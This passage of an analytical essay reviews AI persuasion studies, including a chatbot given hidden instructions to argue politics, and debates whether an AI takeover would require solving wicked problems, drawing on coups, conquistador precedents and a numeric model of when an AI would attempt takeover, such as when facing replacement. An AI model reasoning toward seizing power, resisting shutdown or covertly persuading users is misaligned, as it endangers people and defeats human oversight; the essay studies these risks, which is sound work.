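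To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so an experienced negotiator might have done better.

The discussions also brought people's views closer together. Agreement, measured as the majority's share of a group minus the minority's, rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. When people in other groups only read one another's opinions, agreement did not change.

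Mediation itself may have mattered more than whether the mediator was an AI. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that views converged similarly in the rounds that the human mediator won.

They also held an online citizens' assembly with a group of 200 people that resembled the British population. After discussion, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Mediation may help least in entrenched disputes, where it is needed most, but one question isn't enough to establish a pattern.

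People can also endorse a statement without agreeing on what to do. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have approved of a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". A council still has to decide how much subsidy to pay and who pays for it.

### Mediation in public life

An AI mediator could be valuable even if it were no better than a human, provided it were much faster. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how American patients, doctors and other experts took 20 years to work out a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. The Habermas Machine writes its statements in seconds, and newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, though the researchers have tested the machine only on small groups.

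No one seems to have independently replicated the 2024 results yet. Some public bodies already use AI for the easier job of sorting what people say. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a bitterly contested land-use issue. This can help officials understand a dispute better without changing anyone's mind.

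Deliberation also takes people's time, however fast the mediator is. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them, which would allow much larger discussions. But a tenant may not accept a compromise that her representative accepted.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that even Habermas did not think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* warns that too much automation could remove the "productive friction" that makes deliberation worthwhile, and leave people less able to take part in democracy.

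### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

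The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat. The AI systems moved it by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Points moved (out of 100) | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
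| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research on those issues, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

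The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect.

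In the debates over policy, the AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were poor at spotting the false ones.

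This is weak evidence that greater intelligence makes a persuader much more effective, since the AI was no better than a coached debater at the same speed. Similarly, an earlier study with nearly 77,000 British participants found that developers can train very small models to be as persuasive as the largest ones, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

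A superintelligence might discover much better methods of persuasion. But it probably couldn't gain much more by writing faster, because the AI already sent people about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, and people can only read so much in that time.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation. A company that wanted to change its users' politics would have to do it while they asked about other things, such as recipes or tax returns. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed.

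Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built a chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some ordinary-version users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

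The open conversation changed the share of people who supported a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of hidden arguments changed it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden arguments had a barely detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

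Part of this tenfold gap arose because many people never saw the arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was about

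0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the effect on the whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the gap, and other causes must explain the remaining factor of about five.

One likely cause is that the hidden arguments were short. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the relevant sentences totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another is that many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old when their effect was measured, while the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, the estimated effect of seeing an argument was about twice as large, at 0.14. That comparison is rough, because these people may have differed from the rest in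 other ways.

Repetition did not seem to help. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for arguments saw more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but more users would probably notice. Even these restrained arguments made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company that trained its model to persuade, or didn't mind losing users, might influence people more.

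### Would people act against their own interest?

Besides their prediction about forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the evidence is already disproving this claim. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about the people it debated, was usually more persuasive than human opponents. It also cites suicides and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II that followed conversations with chatbots. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The other cases are far more serious, but they don't show whether a trained human manipulator would have been less effective, or how much the chatbot contributed.

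The donation experiment comes closer, because the AI beat professionals and participants gave up real money. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies with £1 at stake, because someone who wants to help children is not clearly acting against their own interest by giving a few pence.

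In a quiz with cash rewards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was more persuasive than paid humans even when the aim was to mislead the players, and the misleading advice affected what players earned. This is only a partial test, because the humans were not trained persuaders and the players thought they were acting in their own interest.

So the prediction has not really been tested. A proper test might compare how many people AI and experienced fraudsters could each persuade to hand over their savings, but no ethics committee would allow it. The prediction may also matter less than it seems, because a persuader can often get what it wants by convincing people that an action is in their interest when it isn't.

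### From opinions to political power

Even open persuasion mostly wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

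A persuader also has to reach people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose a tenth of a city's residents each have one long conversation with an AI about a rent subsidy. If the effect is the same as in the British experiments, average support across the city would rise by about 1.3 points immediately (a tenth of 12.9), but only about 0.2 points of that would remain some months later. A shift of this size could decide a close vote but would not end the dispute.

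Getting even a tenth of residents to take part would be hard. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These shares could grow as people rely on AI for more of their decisions. Regular conversations might also keep the effect from fading, but the British experiments did not test this.

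Opposing sides can both use AI to persuade. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more, in either direction. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that support moved by nearly four points out of 100 in the American trials. If landlords and tenants both had such chatbots, the effects might largely cancel out, leaving the city as divided as before. That would not happen if one side had a much better system, or if the company supplying both sides decided which positions its models would argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then flow to the supplier.

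Changed opinions also have to lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated. It also found that fact-heavy conversations, which changed opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A resident who now supports the subsidy may not vote, and the council may still refuse to fund it. Someone seeking power might need to persuade only a few well-placed officials, and we can learn little about how hard that would be from averages across thousands of strangers.

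## Does seizing power require solving wicked problems?

The argument's second premise, that taking power requires solving wicked problems, looks false for national governments. Hundreds of coups have succeeded since 1950, and the plotters did not have to solve their country's social problems first. An officer overthrowing a president needs enough soldiers to go along for a few days, whereas a city trying to end poverty needs tenants, landlords and taxpayers to cooperate for decades. An AI trying to take over the whole world would face more uncertainty and stronger opposition than any of those plotters, and some of its difficulties would resemble those of planners dealing with wicked problems.

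### Bostrom's argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) breaks the usual argument about AI takeover risk into steps. People find it hard to specify what they want from an AI, so it may pursue something else. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to keep running, because it can't achieve much once people shut it down. If it can improve its own abilities, it may quickly become far more intelligent than people. It can then anticipate and defeat their attempts to correct the problem.

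The last step turns intelligence into power. Bostrom defended it in *Superintelligence* by arguing that one project might get far ahead of all the others. Teams competing to develop a new technology have often been a few months or a few years apart. If an AI went from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability within weeks, the leading team could complete that change before any other team began it. If the change took decades, several teams would probably go through it at the same time, and none would dominate.

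Bostrom also listed abilities that could turn such a lead into control, including planning, hacking, manipulating people, making money, developing weapons and designing better AI. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, summarises them. Bostrom thought that an AI with one of these abilities could use it to acquire others, and that it would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act openly.

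An AI following this path would only have to be much better than its opponents at a few things, and would never have to govern well or settle a dispute about values. But the argument depends on the size of the AI's lead, which nobody knows, and an AI only slightly ahead could not count on winning.

### Smaller advantages

An AI could do enormous harm with much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning global damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI could have a major strategic advantage without being superintelligent in every domain, if it were good enough at a few dangerous things. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. For example, someone with only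 human intelligence could start a world war if they commanded a nuclear arsenal.

Causing a catastrophe is also less like a wicked problem than taking over, because it requires lasting cooperation from almost no one. Sotala adds that a catastrophe could disrupt institutions and make it harder for governments to coordinate, which might give a later AI a better chance of taking over.

Karnofsky argues that a takeover would not require superintelligence, because AIs with ordinary human abilities could win through their numbers. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running a copy of it. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running each copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year. The computing power used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for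 a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If training took 10²⁶ operations and the computation needed to run each copy stayed the same, the number would be about 30,000, although a company may own far more computing power than it uses to train one system.

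Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and leaves the reasons for other essays. He expects a large population of AIs to find some way to stop people from switching off the servers, which is plausible but speculative. Still, greater numbers probably help more with seizing power than with social policy. The larger side often wins a fight, but another 300 million advisers would do little to settle who should pay for a rent subsidy.

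### Rittel and Webber's ten properties

We can test the premise more directly by asking whether a takeover has each of the ten properties of a wicked problem. The table assumes a single AI with a settled goal.

| Property | Does a takeover have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Mostly no | The AI can decide for itself what counts as control |
| 2. No stopping rule | Mostly no | It can stop when nobody is able to remove it, though new rivals may appear later |
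| 3. Better or worse instead of right or wrong | Mostly no | It can judge the result by its own standard alone |
| 4. No immediate or final test | Partly | It can't fully test a plan beforehand, but it would soon see whether people could still stop it |
| 5. One-shot attempts | Yes | A failed attempt warns people, who may shut it down |
| 6. No complete list of solutions | Yes | There may always be a plan or a defence that it hasn't considered |
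| 7. Essentially unique | Yes | Nobody has ever taken over the world |
| 8. Symptom of another problem | Mostly no | It can overcome people's resistance without curing the causes |
| 9. Rival explanations | Partly | It may misunderstand why a plan is failing, but no other faction has to accept its explanation |
| 10. No right to be wrong | No | It doesn't answer to the people it harms |

Some of these answers are debatable. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, points out that "control" and "power" are vague words, so even the AI might be unsure whether it had won. But it is fairly clear that a takeover has several of the properties that limit a planner's knowledge and almost none of those that come from having to agree with other people, which Rittel and Webber suspected were the most wicked. Each attempt is also risky and hard to undo.

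Many tasks are difficult in this way without being wicked. Before Apollo 11, nobody had landed on the moon, NASA could not rehearse the whole landing, and a serious mistake would have killed the crew. The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could land people on the moon could not fix the problems of its inner cities. One reason is that everyone involved in the landing agreed on what success would look like. Unlike NASA, however, an AI trying to overpower people would have to deal with their resistance.

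Those people would have to agree with one another, a problem the AI didn't have. Governments would have to decide whether a system was dangerous, which systems to shut down, and who should bear the cost. A company that earned billions from a system would probably judge the evidence differently from a rival that didn't. They might agree quickly after an open attack, but by then it could be too late. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but notes that in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

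### Several AIs with different goals

Several AIs that wanted different things would also have trouble agreeing. Suppose any two of three AIs, A, B and C, are strong enough to take over together and divide the world's resources, counted as 100 units. A and B agree to take 50 each, leaving C with nothing. C then offers B 60 and keeps 40, which is better for both of them. Now A has nothing, so A offers C an equal split, and C accepts because 50 is more than 40.

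However the three AIs divide the total, the two smallest shares add up to at most two-thirds of it, so the two AIs that hold them could both gain by splitting everything between themselves and leaving out the third. The new division could be overturned in the same way. The same kind of cycle allowed a chair to lead the councillors from one budget to another.

Disagreement among the AIs could delay a takeover or cause them to expose one another's plans, but people shouldn't rely on it. Copies of one model might all have the same goal, and AIs with different goals might postpone their disagreement until they had taken power. Karnofsky similarly warns that a balance of power between companies or governments offers little protection if their AIs would rather cooperate with one another than with humans.

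### Is intelligence a good source of power?

Grace doubts that intelligence brings as much power as the takeover argument assumes. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mainly from knowledge other people have accumulated and a society that lets him use it. The Manhattan Project still needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the century, working on it.

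An AI can read much of what humanity has learned, and Grace expects it to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But it may lack a citizen's advantages. If it can't own property or vote, and its wages go to the company that owns it, its work may increase other people's power rather than its own. People may also distrust it. Money, allies and social standing help someone gain power, and Grace knows of no reason why intelligence should always outweigh them.

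Her evidence from everyday life supports the same conclusion. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These comparisons are useful, but they cover a narrow range of intelligence. An IQ of 130 is roughly in the top 2%, whereas a superintelligence would by definition be far more intelligent than any human. People with high IQs also don't act as a group with a single goal, as copies of an AI might.

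Grace's discussion of headroom is more favourable to the AI. She expects plenty of room for improvement in competitive tasks, because a player gains by being better than the opponent, however good both already are. So a superintelligence might easily beat us in a contest for power without being able to improve society much.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and say that power matters rather than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as our Stone Age ancestors, but our knowledge and technology let us change the planet's climate. An AI could likewise become more capable without becoming more powerful, if people restricted what it could do.

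Narayanan and Kapoor think we should concentrate on stopping capability from becoming power. Companies can give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and build in fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. People could also use AI tools of their own, so we should compare an AI with people who have AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap between them to stay small.

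*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that intelligence is a useful concept even if we can't measure it on a single scale. Size is similar, in that nobody doubts a jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though whether a long, thin snake is larger depends on what we measure. The group also sees no reason why the limit of ability in forecasting or persuasion should be at the human level. It agrees that restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but it compares using them against a much more capable AI to relying on a good password when a national intelligence agency wants your data.

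The reply also gives evidence that people are handing over access quickly. In a survey it cites from about 2025, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and that summer the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious ones, such as hospitals and courts. But using a chatbot to draft a memo gives it very little power. The figures would be much more worrying if they counted the decisions officials let AI make without checking.

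Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish intelligence from power, and the distinction weakens any argument that infers power directly from intelligence. But it doesn't support the premise that seizing power requires solving wicked problems. On their account, an AI with few permissions would fail to take over because people had restricted it, whether or not it could solve poverty. An AI that already ran a country's weapons and communications would need less intelligence to take over.

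### Chess without pieces

A small advantage in resources can sometimes outweigh a large advantage in intelligence. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines playing chess against a machine 100 times more intelligent than any human. He would lose on equal terms but win easily if the machine had only its king and pawns, because no player, however intelligent, could win from that position. He thinks a 30-second head start would be enough for a great human player to beat the machine consistently in the strategy game *StarCraft*.

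Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent starts with whatever resources it has and must defeat every nation. He thinks no strategy could win consistently because humanity is too large and chaotic, and that a superintelligence would know this. He asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather.

The point about resources is sound, but nobody knows how large a handicap a superintelligence could overcome. A version of the chess program Leela, trained to play without its queen, beats many strong amateurs in fast games. Most players would have thought this handicap hopeless, though it is much smaller than losing every piece except the king. Leela plays well from bad positions partly by complicating them so that human opponents make mistakes.

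The objection about weather is weaker. A reader replied that an agent doesn't need a forecast if its plan works in any weather, much as the pinball player can score without predicting where the ball will go. The reader also noted that Hoel's claim depends heavily on the word "consistently", because a strategy that usually fails might still succeed once.

Hoel's lone agent also starts with almost nothing, while most takeover scenarios begin after people have given AI systems substantial access. Another reader of his essay expected humanity to hand over decisions voluntarily until it depended on AI as it now depends on electricity. Sotala describes a similar case in which a company's AI officially only gives advice, but nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it because it has never been wrong. An AI in that position would start with most of the advantages, unlike Hoel's agent.

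### War and politics as wicked problems

A stronger defence of the premise is that conflict is wicked. Opponents adapt, allies want different things, and victory in battle may settle little. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote in the 19th century that the result of a war is never final, because the defeated side may see it as a temporary setback. In 2008, five years into the Iraq war, the US Army published a campaign-planning guide that borrowed Rittel and Webber's idea of wicked problems. American troops had taken Baghdad in about three weeks, but then spent years fighting insurgents and trying to build a government that Iraq's rival groups would accept.

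The Iraq War only partly supports the premise. Removing Saddam Hussein was a fairly well-defined task, and the American army did it quickly. The wicked problem was creating a stable democracy without losing more lives or money than American voters would tolerate. An AI trying only to disable its opponents would not need to do that, though it might face resistance like the Iraqi insurgency if it had to rule them afterwards.

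Some of the difficulty does come before victory. An AI that needed human allies would have to offer them something, and they might want incompatible things. Politicians forming coalitions have the same problem and rarely solve it for long. But the coalition only has to hold together until it wins, and a dishonest leader can promise the same job to several people. AI would probably be good at this kind of bargaining, since it has already outperformed skilled humans at persuasion, although the effects on people's opinions mostly faded within months.

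### How often do coups succeed?

Coups provide the best large dataset on small groups seizing power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. It combines 14 earlier lists, with the doubtful cases checked against historical records, and finds 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

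Coup attempts succeeded at similar rates across most of the world, from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia. Europe had only 12 attempts, and a third of them succeeded. Coups became less common over time, but 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

These plotters had ordinary human intelligence, and their countries' wicked problems mostly outlasted them. Their success is direct evidence against the premise that seizing power requires solving such problems, at least in a single state. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that a small group can take over a country because most soldiers care less about who should rule than about ending up on the winning side. If everyone expects a coup to succeed, hardly anyone resists it, so it succeeds. People's reactions to a forecast often frustrate planners, but during a coup they can help the plotters.

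The figure of about half needs several qualifications:

- Success means holding power for only seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed this test because they removed President Gorbachev for just three.
- The plotters already had positions inside the state, and many commanded troops. An AI would have a comparable position only if people gave it one or helped it.
- The count leaves out plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression.
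- Plotters choose when to act. Many would-be plotters presumably saw that their chances were poor and did nothing, so a group picked at random would do much worse than 50%.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% if we exclude the conspiracies, but falls to 41% if we include them. The exact numbers may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would soon substantially revise their own data.

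A world takeover would be much harder than a coup. The rest of the world usually lets a coup happen, because a new president in one country threatens few others. An AI seizing the whole world would give every government and army a reason to resist. It might take over one state first and then expand, but that would give neighbouring states time to react.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups of outsiders have sometimes conquered much larger societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) collects three examples from the early 16th century. Kokotajlo, who now works at AI Futures Project, was responding to what he later called a simplistic model of military conflict, in which nobody can take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

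| Leader | Initial force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519 | About 500 men | Aztec empire of several million people | Captured the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Spain had full control by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | States around the Indian Ocean | Captured the main strategic ports by 1513 |

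Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, and his own superiors sent an army to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought one another during their conquest. Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese were especially good at diplomacy because they had practised on earlier expeditions. He concludes that a small force can win without much information or unity, and with only moderately better technology and cunning. He infers that an AI might not need extraordinary powers either.

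The most common objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico, and the Inca were already suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. Afonso's victories are the strongest evidence for this reply, but they are also the least like a takeover, because he had regular support from Portugal and captured ports rather than whole empires.

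A more serious objection is that Cortés did not really win with a small force. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish made up about 1% of his army or less. The allies, including the city-state of Tlaxcala, resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. It may be more accurate to say that a coalition of Mexican peoples overthrew the Aztecs and that the Spanish then took control of the coalition.

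Cortés needed his allies to share an enemy, but he didn't need to settle their disputes. The Spanish later broke the treaties they had signed. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly look like a war between humans, in which the winning side depends on AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers. Deep disagreements within a society could make this easier, because a losing group has more reason to accept help from an outsider.

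The three examples are also all famous victories, so they show that such a conquest is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often an attempt would work. Kokotajlo argues that these expeditions were not just the lucky few among many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But other expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland with him survived.

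### When would an AI attempt a takeover?

Even an AI that could succeed might decide against trying. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and the status quo at 20, and its chance of success is p. An attempt is better than the status quo if

p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0 > 20

so it should try only if its chance is above 20%. If the status quo is worth only 5 to it, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it, it should try at anything above 5%. The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. With a value of F for failure and S for the status quo, it is

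(S − F)/(100 − F)

| Value of the status quo | Threshold if failure is worth 0 | Threshold if failure is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 20 | 20% | 47% |
| 90 | 90% | 93% |

Grace thinks most goals resemble the bottom row. For example, she would like some romance in her life, and ruling the universe might help a little, but trying to rule it would take an absurd amount of effort. An AI whose goal is to increase Amazon's market share could probably do so quite well without overthrowing anyone. One of Hoel's readers similarly argued that staying alive in a safe niche would be much easier for an AI than conquering the world. Takeover would be more tempting for an AI whose goal needed vast resources, or one that expected people to change its goal.

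The unpredictability of war and politics affects this calculation less than we might expect. Suppose the AI thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. Its overall chance is then 25%, so if success is worth 100, failure 0 and the status quo 20, it should still try. Uncertainty deters the AI only if it lowers the average chance of success or if the AI can learn more by waiting.

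Waiting has its own risks when there are rivals. Sotala points out that an AI might act on slim odds if it expected another AI to act first. Suppose its chance is 10% today and would be 40% next year, but there is an 80% chance that a rival takes over before then and leaves it with nothing. If it waits, its overall chance of success is

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

or 8%, so it does better by attempting a takeover now, even though it will probably fail.

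An AI could also misjudge its chances. Hoel expects a superintelligence to recognise a hopeless position, but a less capable system might not, and one mistaken system is enough. If 20 AIs each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. The number 5% is invented, and systems built in similar ways might all make the same mistake or all avoid it. But a hard problem deters only those who recognise that it is hard, and an AI with a major strategic advantage could kill millions of people in an attempt that had no real chance of success.

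## Could an AI gain or keep power while governing badly?

An AI that seized power would still have to keep it. Planning failures could matter more after the takeover than during it, because a ruler who wrecks the economy may lose the soldiers, officials and workers the regime depends on. The AI could largely ignore wicked problems unless bad government reliably brings rulers down, in which case it would have to deal with at least some of them to stay in power.

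### Why large state schemes fail

*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) gives the best-known account of how powerful governments fail. An official in the capital can't know every field and family, so the state tries to make society "legible", or easy to read from above. It imposes surnames and standard measures, and maps who owns what. Early states had few such records. Scott explains in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that their officials either demanded too much, so that people fled or revolted, or left available resources unused.

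The trouble starts when officials rebuild the world to match their records. In the late 18th century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began replacing mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut down. The first crop did very well, but the next grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. The mistake took about a century to become clear.

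Tanzania's government did something similar to people. Between 1973 and 1976 it moved at least five million of them into planned villages, often by force and often far from the fields they knew how to farm. Food production fell. Scott argues that no plan can contain all the practical knowledge such farmers have. In his view, the worst disasters happened when a state had simplified society in this way, its planners had great faith in science, its government was willing to use force, and its population was too weak to resist.

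A superintelligence could keep far more detailed records than a Tanzanian official, so it would need to simplify less. The forest is stronger evidence than the villages that it could still fail, because trees don't resist or hide information. Even a ruler that cared nothing for people would depend on soil, water and machines that it might not fully understand.

But the planners usually kept power despite these failures. Scott points out that Soviet collectivisation, though disastrous for farming, was a success for the state, which could now take grain from peasants it had struggled to tax. Millions starved in 1932 and 1933, but the Communist Party ruled until 1991. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, stayed in office until he stepped down in 1985.

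### Would AI make a better bureaucracy?

In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) doubt that AI could replace human bureaucracy with something free of its faults. They compare language models to markets and government offices, which also compress vast amounts of information into summaries that people can use. Every summary leaves something out, and the omission often benefits somebody. In 19th-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then added just enough good grain to a poor batch to lift it into a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how the system hurt them.

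A more intelligent system could produce better summaries. But the essay also argues that people want incompatible things from a bureaucracy, and intelligence would help less with that. People want a housing office to treat everyone alike but make allowances for hardship, and to decide quickly but hear every appeal. No design is best by all these standards, so whoever runs the office has to settle for one that is good enough. Because this limit comes from people's conflicting demands, it applies however intelligent the manager is, but it applies much less to a ruler that doesn't care what people want from the office.

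Farrell and Shalizi also warn that AI could hide problems from the officials who rely on it. If a government trains its models to avoid embarrassing subjects, its own staff may fail to notice discontent. They cite Maoist China as a precedent, where provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Despite this failure, Mao was still chairman of the party when he died in 1976.

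### Military occupations since 1815

Most people would probably see an AI ruler as an outsider, so foreign occupation may be a closer comparison than home-grown dictatorship. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 completed military occupations since 1815. He judged whether each had secured the occupier's interests, including after the troops left, and whether the gains outweighed the losses. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed. Six of the successes began around the end of the Second World War. Edelstein later extended the count to 26 occupations, still with seven successes.

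Occupiers usually need years to achieve anything. The occupation of Japan began with 450,000 troops and lasted almost seven years. But the longer foreign soldiers stay, the more the population resents them and the more the occupying country wants to bring them home. Edelstein found that occupations were more likely to succeed if people needed help to rebuild, if they and the occupier feared the same enemy, and if the occupier credibly promised to leave. Where people did not need help to rebuild, 11 of 13 occupations failed. In 1945 Japan's cities were in ruins, and the Japanese were worried about the Soviet Union.

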